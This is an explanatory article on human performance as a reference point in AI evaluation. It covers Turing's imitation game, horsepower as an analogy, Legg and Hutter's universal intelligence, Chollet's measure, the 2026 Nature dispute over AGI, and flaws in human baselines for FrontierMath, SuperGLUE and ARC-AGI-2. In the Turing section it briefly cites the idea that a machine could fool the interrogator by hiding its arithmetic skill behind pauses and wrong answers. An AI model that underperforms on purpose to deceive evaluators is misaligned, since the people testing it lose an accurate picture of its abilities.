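# Human performance as a reference point for evaluating AI, without defining intelligence by human cognition

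## Three ways to use people as a standard for machines

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, a human reference point is a level of human performance that marks a scale without defining what the scale measures. Researchers have compared machines with people since the early days of the field, mostly for practical reasons. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give two in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. The comparison helps to determine when a system can take over work that people do. It also helps policy-makers and the public to judge risks, since everyone has some intuition about what a person can do. A score of 71 on an unfamiliar chemistry test means little to most readers unless they also know that, say, working chemists score 65 on it.

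Most such comparisons use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Most systems tested today are language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables them to answer questions and follow instructions. Many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or opening web pages. The harness is the software around a model that gives it the task, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test under stated conditions.

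On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the field average about 70%, and Romero and colleagues cite scores of 85 to 88% for leading models. They also cite tests of agents in which the best systems reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. Such results lead to contradictory headlines that may both be right, because "human-level" has no fixed meaning until someone names the benchmark and the people who took it.

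### Mark, definition, requirement

Claims about machines use people as a standard in three ways, often in similar words. The first is to measure the size of a task in a familiar unit, as when a test designer writes that a programming task took experts four hours. This claim can be checked against the time the experts actually took, but it doesn't establish what a different kind of solver would need.

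Someone who holds that intelligence is what humans have uses people as a definition. Under that definition, no observation of a machine could reveal another kind of intelligence, because the word would not apply to it. A regulator who demands that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a careful driver uses people as a requirement. This is a decision about what to allow on the road, so someone can think it too lenient or too strict without disputing any measurement.

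In everyday talk, people can slide from mark to definition without noticing. Suppose a bookkeeper needs ten minutes to add up a long page of figures, and a spreadsheet does it at once. "Ten minutes' work for a bookkeeper" is a sound mark for the amount of adding. But someone who then says that the spreadsheet does a bookkeeper's job may be surprised when it includes an invoice that a clerk entered twice, which a bookkeeper would have noticed. People who are good at adding figures usually also have some sense of what the figures are for, so it is easy to treat a mark that measured only the adding as if it covered the bookkeeper's other abilities. The same slide can lead people to underrate the machine. A colleague who insists that the spreadsheet is not really adding, because it has no idea of money, is also defining adding by what goes on in a bookkeeper.

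Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter note in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that people once regarded memory and numerical calculation as defining features of human intelligence, and that the concept of intelligence keeps changing as technology advances. Chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* later became popular milestones for AI. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, consider such complex but specific tasks unsuitable for evaluating a machine's intelligence.

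The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a more recent case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay on her NeurIPS 2025 lecture. An AI system solves a benchmark of problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and observers conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. She takes the example from other researchers, who object that expert reasoning also requires common sense, adaptability and metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), which the olympiad problems do not cover. Mitchell adds that exams for people rest on assumptions about the test taker that may not hold for a system that can memorise enormous amounts of text or exploit accidental patterns in the questions.

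### Turing's imitation game

The best-known proposal for judging machines by people comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, though readers still disagree about how he meant to use people as a standard. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think but declined to answer by defining "machine" and "think". He argued that if common usage determined what the words meant, a Gallup poll could answer the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game instead.

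A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in a separate room, who has to work out which of them is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's place.

Later in Turing's paper, the machine's opponent is a man. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to the paper, thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to pass specifically as a woman. He reads the game between man and woman as a way to score the machine, which has to fool interrogators as often as the man does. The man's success rate works much like a human baseline.

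Turing chose carefully which human properties should count. Typed messages keep looks and voices out of the game, because he did not wish to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Two years later, in the BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), Turing said that he did not want to define thinking, and that the important thing was to separate the properties of a brain that one wants to discuss from the rest. His extreme example was that a brain has the consistency of cold porridge, but nobody wants to conclude from this that a hard machine cannot think. The introduction to his earlier talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) also quotes the porridge remark.

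Yet the game lets some human properties count that seem irrelevant to intelligence, such as bad arithmetic. In a specimen exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but Copeland mentions that a machine could use a long pause and a plausible wrong answer as a tactic. A machine can therefore do better in the game by hiding its skill at arithmetic.

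Turing recognized that a machine might fail his imitation game because it does something that ought to count as thinking but is very different from what a man does. A man who tried to pass as a machine, he wrote, would likewise give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic. He called this objection a very strong one, and answered only that nobody need worry about it if some machine does play the game well. His answer deals with machines that pass but leaves open what to conclude about a machine that fails.

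Copeland infers that Turing offered a criterion for thinking rather than a definition of it. In his view, success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing spontaneously shows that someone is alive, although a person can be alive without it. Turing's concession about unfamiliar kinds of thinking and his remark on the radio both support this reading. Still, Turing had written that his new questions "replace" the old one, and many readers understandably took this as a definition.

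In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy treated Turing's game as a definition of thinking. They objected that a machine could in principle pass by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, which few people would call thinking. Copeland replies that the table refutes the game only as a definition, because a definition must hold in every possible world. No actual computer could store such a table and search it in reasonable time, so the game may still be a good test in our world. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on whether one reads Turing as using people to define thinking or to test for it.

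*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) uses a parable to show the drawback of taking humans as the template. On a Nordic island where the only known flying animals are seagulls, two philosophers try to define flight and fail. They agree instead that a machine certainly flies if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats and hummingbirds. The philosophers insist that failure proves nothing, but a test that only seagulls can pass is a poor way to learn about flight. French concluded that the imitation game tests intelligence as humans practise it. He also objected that it allows no degrees of intelligence, although sparrows, dogs and eight-year-old children seem to differ by degree.

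French also argued that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass the Turing test. An interrogator might ask how well "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear, or a glamorous film star, as a name, and people answer such questions from a lifetime of associations. Peter Turney disputed this in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, where he used statistics from a very large collection of text to show how a computer without a body can answer them appropriately. His reply weakens French's prediction about who can pass, but it doesn't affect the seagull parable, which concerns what one may conclude from a failure.

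### Feet and horses

A human unit does not have to work like the Seagull Test. Romero and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by comparing such a unit to the foot. One can take the average size of a human foot as a reference, derive smaller and larger units from it, and use them to measure people's feet and then other objects. A table can be three feet long without resembling a foot in any other way, because "longer" gets its meaning from laying two things side by side and the foot just sets the size of the unit.

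Horsepower shows the steps in more detail. In the late eighteenth century the Scottish engineer James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to customers who used horses, so he needed to express an engine's output in horses. By one account he reckoned that a horse walked a circle of 12 feet radius 2.4 times a minute while it turned a mill wheel, pulling with a force of 180 pounds. Power is force times distance, divided by time, which gives

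180 × 2.4 × 2π × 12 ≈ 32,600 foot-pounds per minute.

Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton set one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds per minute. Other engineers' estimates for a horse ran from about 23,000 to 44,000. A different choice would have changed every engine's rating, but not which of two engines was more powerful. The unit also describes horses poorly, since a horse can sustain roughly one horsepower over a working day and reach nearly fifteen for a few seconds. Manufacturers still rate electric motors in horsepower, and nobody takes the rating to mean that a motor works like a horse.

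Turing avoided a circle of this kind when he explained what a digital computer is. He began with a human computer, a person who calculates by fixed rules with pencil and paper, but warned that using this explanation as a definition would risk circularity. So he described the machine by its parts: a store for information, a unit that carries out the operations, and a control that makes sure the machine follows its instructions in the right order. The human computer helps a newcomer grasp the idea, but the definition doesn't depend on the comparison. Horsepower avoids circularity in a similar way, because power is defined without reference to horses and can be measured the same way in a horse and an engine.

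### Where the comparison with length may break

Length is a single quantity, so a table that is longer than a bench in feet is also longer in metres. Whether intelligence works this way is in dispute, and Legg and Hutter begin their attempt at a formal definition by admitting that nobody really knows what intelligence is. A single score works tolerably well for people, because those who do well on one standard intelligence test tend to do well on others, though critics question whether the tests cover more than a part of intelligence. But this correlation among people need not extend to machines. A spreadsheet is better at addition than any person but cannot hold a conversation, so its skill at addition doesn't indicate how well it can do anything else.

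Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *Unbridled mental power*, compares the rivalry between AI and the human mind to that between the engine and the horse. Engineers could state exactly how far an engine outdid a horse because horsepower measures power alone and leaves out everything else a horse can do, such as finding its own way home.

Romero and colleagues accept that one scale is not enough and propose one for each capability, with human performance marked on each. They also ask whether difficulty works the same way in people and AI systems. If it does not, ranking tasks by human difficulty may not produce a scale for machines at all. They answer that human and AI errors do correlate once someone has found a good proxy for difficulty, citing simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, where success falls along a smooth curve as the proxy rises. This is decent evidence for those tasks, but much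 weaker evidence for tasks where nobody has found a good proxy.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) sets a stricter condition for comparing intelligence as a whole. The system must be able to learn the same range of tasks as a typical human, and the comparison should be based on how efficiently it reaches a human expert's skill, not on the highest skill it reaches. A measure such as "four hours for an expert" need not meet this condition unless someone treats it as a measure of general intelligence.

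Even giving humans and machines the same task with the same correct answers may not be enough to compare their abilities. In 1904 Germans admired a horse, Clever Hans, that tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and an official study declared his abilities genuine. As Mitchell recounts, the psychologist Oscar Pfungst had established by 1907 that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse was reading small changes in the questioner's expression. A schoolchild's score on the same sums would have been a good human baseline, but comparing Hans's score with it would not have shown whether he could do arithmetic.

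A foot can measure a table because both have length, and anyone can check this by laying one against the other. We can't assume that people and AI systems share a property that can be compared this way. What must be true for a human reference point on a scale to be informative about a system unlike us?

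## Definitions of intelligence with and without humans in them

Human performance is a useful reference point for evaluating a machine only if the scale measures a property that both can have. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without mentioning people, as physicists define power without mentioning horses. Others deliberately include people in the definition, usually because they want to know when machines will be able to do what people do.

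Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is the best-known attempt to define intelligence without mentioning humans. It condenses experts' definitions of human intelligence into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent can be anything that takes in information and acts on it, including a dog. The formula Legg and Hutter built from this sentence doesn't mention humans either.

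### Universal intelligence

In the formula, an environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if it guesses right. Always guessing "one" works well with fair coins. If the coins are biased, a better agent notices after a while and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that an agent understands instructions, just as people train dogs with well-timed treats because explaining a trick to a dog doesn't help much.

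The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum includes every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen general-purpose computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count most.

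The sum needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, an examiner who shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test expects 10 to follow and would mark 58 wrong, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula.

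A toy case with invented numbers shows how the weights work. Suppose that only three environments exist, and that two agents, A and B, earn these rewards in them:

| Environment | A's reward | B's reward | Length on machine 1 | Length on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 bits | 2 bits |

On machine 1, the coin game has weight 1/2, the maze 1/4 and the card game 1/8. The scores are

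A: 1/2 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.2 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.525

B: 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.5125

so A is slightly more intelligent. On machine 2, the weights are 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4:

A: 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/2 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.2625

B: 1/8 × 0.4 + 1/2 × 0.8 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.675

Now B wins easily, although both agents behave exactly as before.

The lengths differ because a reference machine is a bit like a programming language. If the language has a built-in command for mazes, a maze takes only a short program. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translator program of fixed length, so mathematicians can often ignore such differences, since ten extra bits add little to a program of a million bits. But in Legg and Hutter's formula, ten bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

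Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They called the score "entirely subjective".

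They also showed that the choice of reference machine can bring the score of AIXI close to zero, even though AIXI is an ideal agent that by construction gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment carries 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

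Leike and Hutter consider the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and no sensible test designer would pick them. However, nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. One could admit only machines with a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. The toy case also suggests that the problem doesn't depend on extreme choices, since a modest change of weights can reverse the order of two agents that are good at different things.

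Even with the reference machine fixed, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition, not a test. They argue that randomness, similarly, shouldn't be defined as passing every known check, because a sequence can do that and still follow a hidden pattern. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a computer can only approach the true value in the limit, so building a practical test isn't straightforward.

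A related but more modest test, Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, has test takers supply the missing letter in a sequence. The test grades each sequence by a computable kind of complexity that also counts a program's running time. The sequence a, d, g, j has complexity 9 and continues with m, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x has complexity 12 and continues with g. People have taken the test, and Legg and Hutter find the results intuitively reasonable. The levels of the scale come from the complexity of the patterns, so human performance serves as a reference point on it, much as a horse's does in horsepower. But the scale covers only letter patterns, and test takers never have to act and deal with the consequences.

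### Chollet's definition: learning, within a scope

Universal intelligence counts the rewards an agent earns, regardless of where its ability to earn them came from. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that the source matters, because developers can produce high skill at any number of tasks by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's priors (what it knew at the start), its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. If two programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength at a new board game, one after 20 games and the other after 10 million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

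Efficiency always depends on which tasks are in scope. Chollet concludes that general AI should be compared with human intelligence and should start from similar priors. Otherwise, the comparison would mix learning with prior knowledge. If a puzzle uses an arrow to show direction, for example, a test taker who already knows about arrows has a head start. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, follows this rule in its benchmark paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The designers allow only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They exclude letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

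Chollet's definition involves humans only in the choice of scope of tasks. One could instead choose tasks suited to octopuses and measure how efficiently octopuses learn them, but the result would not be directly comparable with a human score.

A more serious objection concerns systems that have finished learning. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines acquisition efficiency as the useful structure a system gains, divided by the work it uses up while learning. A trained system that no longer learns has zero acquisition efficiency, but it still has some intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, also questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

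Legg and Hutter discuss an older form of the same question, which is whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can do more. A company that wants a machine for a fixed job needs to know what the machine can do now, but Chollet's measure is more useful if the job keeps changing.

### Definitions that name people

Humans play a larger part in many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broad abilities instead of a single specialty. *ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Human abilities therefore determine both which skills a system must be able to learn and how efficiently it must learn them. This definition makes sense as an engineering target, and it leaves open whether a system that misses the target might have some other kind of intelligence.

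In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues proposed a more detailed human standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes their proposal, which defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. The group took its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the way people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The AI models the group tested this way did well where a lot of knowledge helped but had severe weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories.

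Hendrycks and colleagues base their list of abilities on a well-studied theory of human cognition, which makes it harder to pick only the abilities that a favoured system has. But such a list is unlikely to include an ability that no person has. Legg and Hutter also noted in 2007 that a machine might earn a respectable IQ with separate programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, yet be almost useless at anything else. A broader set of tests makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

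### Four hard cases

Four cases show where the definitions differ: a chess engine, an octopus, a superb reasoner that needs a year for every step, and a system that is strong only where people are weak. An example of the last would be a controller that quickly learns to run chemical plants with ten thousand valves, using readings no person could follow, but can't learn to sort laundry.

| Case | Universal intelligence | Chollet's measure, human scope | ARC Prize's AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI |
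|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Very low | Very low | No | No |
| Octopus | Some, amount unknown | Low | No | No |
| Very slow reasoner | Very high | Very high | Yes, if only actions count | Loses marks for speed |
| Plant controller | Depends on the weights | Low | No | No |

All four definitions lead to the same conclusion about the chess engine. Legg and Hutter place Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played chess at the highest level, below a very simple learning program. The program keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one. It learns easy patterns in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

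An octopus meets neither definition of AGI, but that is weak evidence about its intelligence. It fails because it can't learn most human skills, many of which require speech or hands. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, its score would depend on the rewards it could earn across all computable environments, but nobody knows how to test an octopus on a fair sample of them.

Slow reasoning does not lower a system's universal intelligence score, because the formula counts turns instead of seconds and each environment waits for the next action. Legg and Hutter deliberately left limits on time and computing power out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain would not lead us to call it more intelligent. Chollet's measure accounts for priors and experience but not thinking time, so it does not penalize slow reasoning either. *ARC-AGI-3*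 lists time among the resources a system may use, but the test counts only actions, not the reasoning between them. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, by contrast, treats processing speed as one of the human abilities. Whether slowness counts against intelligence depends on the definition, but it matters in any case to people who need an answer by a deadline.

The definitions differ most on the plant controller. It learns fast in many different chemical plants, so it is not narrow the way Deep Blue is, yet it gets a low score or a "no" under every definition that uses a human list of tasks. Its universal intelligence score depends on how short the programs for chemical plants are on the reference machine. A low score on human tasks would be dangerously reassuring to someone who needs to know what good or harm such a system could do.

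### The 2026 dispute in *Nature*

In an essay published in *Nature* early in 2026, Chen and colleagues claimed that large language models already have human-level general intelligence. They define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They use clear cases to settle what is "sufficient", counting a child, an ordinary adult and Einstein all as generally intelligent.

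ZDNet Korea's *튜링테스트는 통과했지만…AI가 사람처럼 생각할 필요가 있을까*, a Korean summary of the essay by Chen and colleagues, lists four things they do not require for general intelligence: perfection, every possible ability, similarity to people, and superhuman performance. They point out that nobody denies people general intelligence for being unable to move eight arms separately, as an octopus can. They also see requiring a body as a human-centred prejudice, since people would consider an alien intelligent if it had no body and spoke to them by radio.

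Their evidence includes a Turing test from March 2025 in which 73% of the people who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took it for a human, a higher rate than for the actual human participants. They also cite gold-medal results in olympiad mathematics and help with scientific experiments. They argue that people judge one another's intelligence from this kind of evidence, so it should count for machines too.

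In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of a reply they published in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that citing such results as evidence of general intelligence confuses such intelligence with success on tests. They write that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and cite Legg and Hutter's definition in support. They also object that developers now often train models on benchmarks or closely similar material, and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they had never seen, but this does not show that pigeons can reason abstractly.

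Part of this dispute is factual. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models kept giving accurate answers when key information was missing, yet became unstable when the conditions changed slightly. In another study, models and people often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources, but the models stayed confident where people withheld judgment for lack of evidence. Chen and colleagues point to models that solve unpublished mathematics problems, and to training in programming that improves reasoning in other fields. More experiments can show how well a given model handles new problems, but the results may be different for the next model.

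Other evidence in the exchange is less relevant to the question of definition than it seems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite studies of how few occupational tasks AI can reliably perform, but these date from 2023, before the models in dispute existed. They also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, but slow adoption could keep the gain that small even if the models were highly capable. ZDNet Korea reports a survey in which 76% of leading researchers doubted that scaling up present methods would lead to human-level AI. That doubt is a forecast about a method, so a researcher could share it and still accept the essay's definition.

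The rest of the dispute is about how to define general intelligence, so more testing will not settle it. Chen and colleagues require "sufficient" breadth and depth, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues also require reliability under unfamiliar conditions. Two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a highly capable but unreliable system is generally intelligent. Historical evidence can show what researchers used to mean by AGI, but nobody has to keep that meaning.

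Legg and Hutter's definition supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues in requiring success in a wide range of environments, which no fixed set of exams can establish. But it also implies, against them, that a difference in inner process matters only if it leads to different results somewhere. Legg and Hutter would therefore call a gigantic table of stored answers intelligent if it succeeded everywhere. Quattrociocchi and colleagues can still use the process as evidence about how a system would perform in untested situations, and this seems the better form of their argument.

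Salvaggio objects that engineers built language models to produce the signs people use to recognise thought, so using those signs to evaluate the models is circular. This is a strong objection to the 73% result in the Turing test, but a much weaker one to a correct solution to an unpublished mathematics problem, because the proof has to be right regardless of who finds it persuasive.

In *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo (not the Chen of the *Nature* essay) suggests how to judge rival definitions. He follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that an exact replacement for a vague everyday word can be more or less satisfactory, but not correct or incorrect. For example, "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists found a narrower term more useful. By this standard, the *Nature* essay's definition suits someone who asks whether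 machines now match people over a broad range of intellectual work. It is less suitable for deciding whether to leave a machine unsupervised, because a system can have sufficient depth on average and still occasionally fail badly.

### Someone has to choose the environments

Human generality is limited too. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is set up to process signals from the human senses, and they wonder whether a person would score much higher in universal intelligence than some learning programs. This is a good reason not to equate general ability with human ability. The idea of general ability is still meaningful, since a person can deal with far more environments than Deep Blue can, though not all of them.

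Someone who prefers a human standard can answer that people still have to choose the environments in a definition that doesn't mention people. Leike and Hutter proved that if every computable environment counts, no agent does at least as well as another in all of them and better in some, so this kind of comparison can't avoid the choice. At the first point where two agents act differently, some environment gives full reward forever for one agent's action and nothing for the other's. Another environment does the reverse, so each agent beats the other somewhere.

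Other definitions that don't mention people still require someone to make a similar choice. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce more examples that chosen judges can't tell from the originals. Pigeons qualify in one narrow field, since after 15 to 30 days of training they can classify slides of breast tissue for cancer with up to 95% accuracy. But somebody has to pick the concept and the judges, and Ng expects concepts that serve human needs to get the most attention. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London said his team wanted an "agnostic" test and based it on a theory of randomness. Some newer language models did worse on it than older ones. Zenil's team had still decided beforehand to test abstraction and prediction.

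Someone does have to choose, but they can choose environments unrelated to human abilities, as someone might with the plant controller. The choice also matters more than the choice between feet and metres, because it can change which of two agents ranks higher. In the toy case, A beats B only if the coin game's weight exceeds 1.2 times the maze's weight plus 1.4 times the card game's. If a tester publishes the separate rewards, readers can apply their own weights and see whether the ranking changes.

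Human tasks are a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know which human jobs a machine could do. But a definition has to do more than mention humans. Aguilera Briones argued in June 2026 that "better than the average human" at cognitive tasks leaves at least three things unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

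## Which people, tested how: making a human baseline

"Human-level" can refer to an average person, a typical professional, the best person ever tested, or a group that gets credit for a question if any member answers it correctly. Two researchers can therefore test the same people on the same questions and publish very different human baselines.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives answers ranging from 19% to 52%. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of mathematics questions from upper-undergraduate to research level. In 2025 the research organisation invited about forty strong undergraduates and subject experts to a competition at MIT. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours on 23 questions, and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and the teams combined solved 35%, counting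 any question that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best model on the benchmark, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

No team had an expert in each of the four advanced fields, so 19% is probably low for a team with the right knowledge. The 35% is probably high, because it counts up to eight human tries at each question, while o4-mini had one. Epoch AI's best guess for these 23 questions is 20 to 30%. The competition also had a larger share of research-level questions than the full benchmark. Correcting for this raises the human figures to about 30% and 52%. Epoch AI doubts the correction, because it would also put o4-mini at about 37% on the full benchmark, where it scored 19%.

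### "Superhuman" language scores

Similar problems affected earlier claims that AI systems had overtaken people at understanding language. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined these claims. On SuperGLUE, a benchmark of ten language tasks, the best systems beat the human baseline on six tasks, and the human entry ranked eighth overall. But on almost every task, people answered only a small part of the test that the systems answered in full. On six tasks, people saw only 100 questions, which was 3% of the test in one case. A random sample of questions favours neither side, but a few unusually hard questions among 100 can lower the human score by as much as some of the reported gaps between systems and people.

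Some of the official answers were also wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the answer key says it is "true" that washing your hair with it is bad. A careful reader loses a mark, while a system may gain one from accidental patterns that link questions to answers in its training data. Low pay may also have lowered the human scores. Workers averaged $3.60 an hour on one reading task and $23.75 on several others.

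People's answers were also combined differently across tasks. For some tasks, the human score was the average of individual scores, and for others it was the score of a majority vote. Suppose that five people each answer 80% of the questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. Their average is 80%, but the majority is right 94% of the time. Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown either AI or people to be better.

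Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of criticism well beyond language tests in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They drew on measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation to recommend how to design, carry out and report human baselines, then turned the recommendations into a checklist and applied it to 115 existing baselines. They judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. Romero and colleagues, one of whom is Wei, say the common faults include small or convenience samples, different test sets for people and models, and missing estimates of uncertainty.

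Some newer benchmarks avoid these faults. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which tests whether a reader can find gaps that would make a research plan impossible to carry out, compared experts and models on the same sample of 100 items. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of experimental results, reports the degrees, fields and countries of its experts, who answered questions in their own fields.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology. Under it, developers should state how many people took part in the human test, how they recruited them, what qualifications and resources those people had, and how the human test differed from the AI test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against this standard and found noticeable differences. Better baselines are clearly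 feasible, but a few good examples are little evidence of how common they have become.

### ARC-AGI-2: 100% or 60%

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 has two official human scores. In each task, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the benchmark, its results table gave a human panel scores of 100% ("at least 2 humans") and 60% ("average").

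A year later, in February 2026, Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* reported a score of 84.6% for a version of Gemini on the semi-private set, 120 unpublished tasks that ARC Prize uses for its public ranking. Two newspapers could cite the same table, one to report that the model had far surpassed people and the other to report that people were still ahead.

For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people, mostly in San Diego, on a large pool of candidate tasks. Each person received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. A candidate task could be kept only if at least two people solved all or part of it within two attempts. The human figure is 100% because this rule removed every task that would have lowered it.

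The 100% is also the score of a group. Between two and ten people tried each task. Suppose that ten people try every task, and that each of them has an independent 60% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4^10 − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4^9 ≈ 0.998

so ten people who would each score 60% make up a panel that scores 99.8%. Ten runs of a model with the same chance of success would do just as well. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it still favours the panel. The participants tried about 33 grids each on average, so the 100% does not mean that any one person solved the whole set.

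Even the average depends on which tasks are included and how the results are grouped. People in the study solved 62% of the grids they tried, including grids from tasks the designers later rejected. For the remaining tasks, Chollet and colleagues report 66% when they count attempts at single grids and 75% when they group the results by task. Both figures are higher than the 60% in the launch table, probably because they seem to include the public training tasks, many of which are easy.

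The average for the semi-private set may also be lower than 60%. By one reading of a chart in the paper, about 4.8 people solved a typical task in this set. If nine people tried it, the success rate is 53%, but if eight did, it is 60%. Chollet and colleagues say only that between two and ten people tried each task, so we can't tell from the paper which rate is closer.

All of these averages probably understate what the participants could have done. Someone who earns $5 per solved task and has 90 minutes does best to skip a hard task and look for an easier one. Chollet and colleagues counted any view of a task longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked at a task for ten seconds and moved on was counted as failing it.

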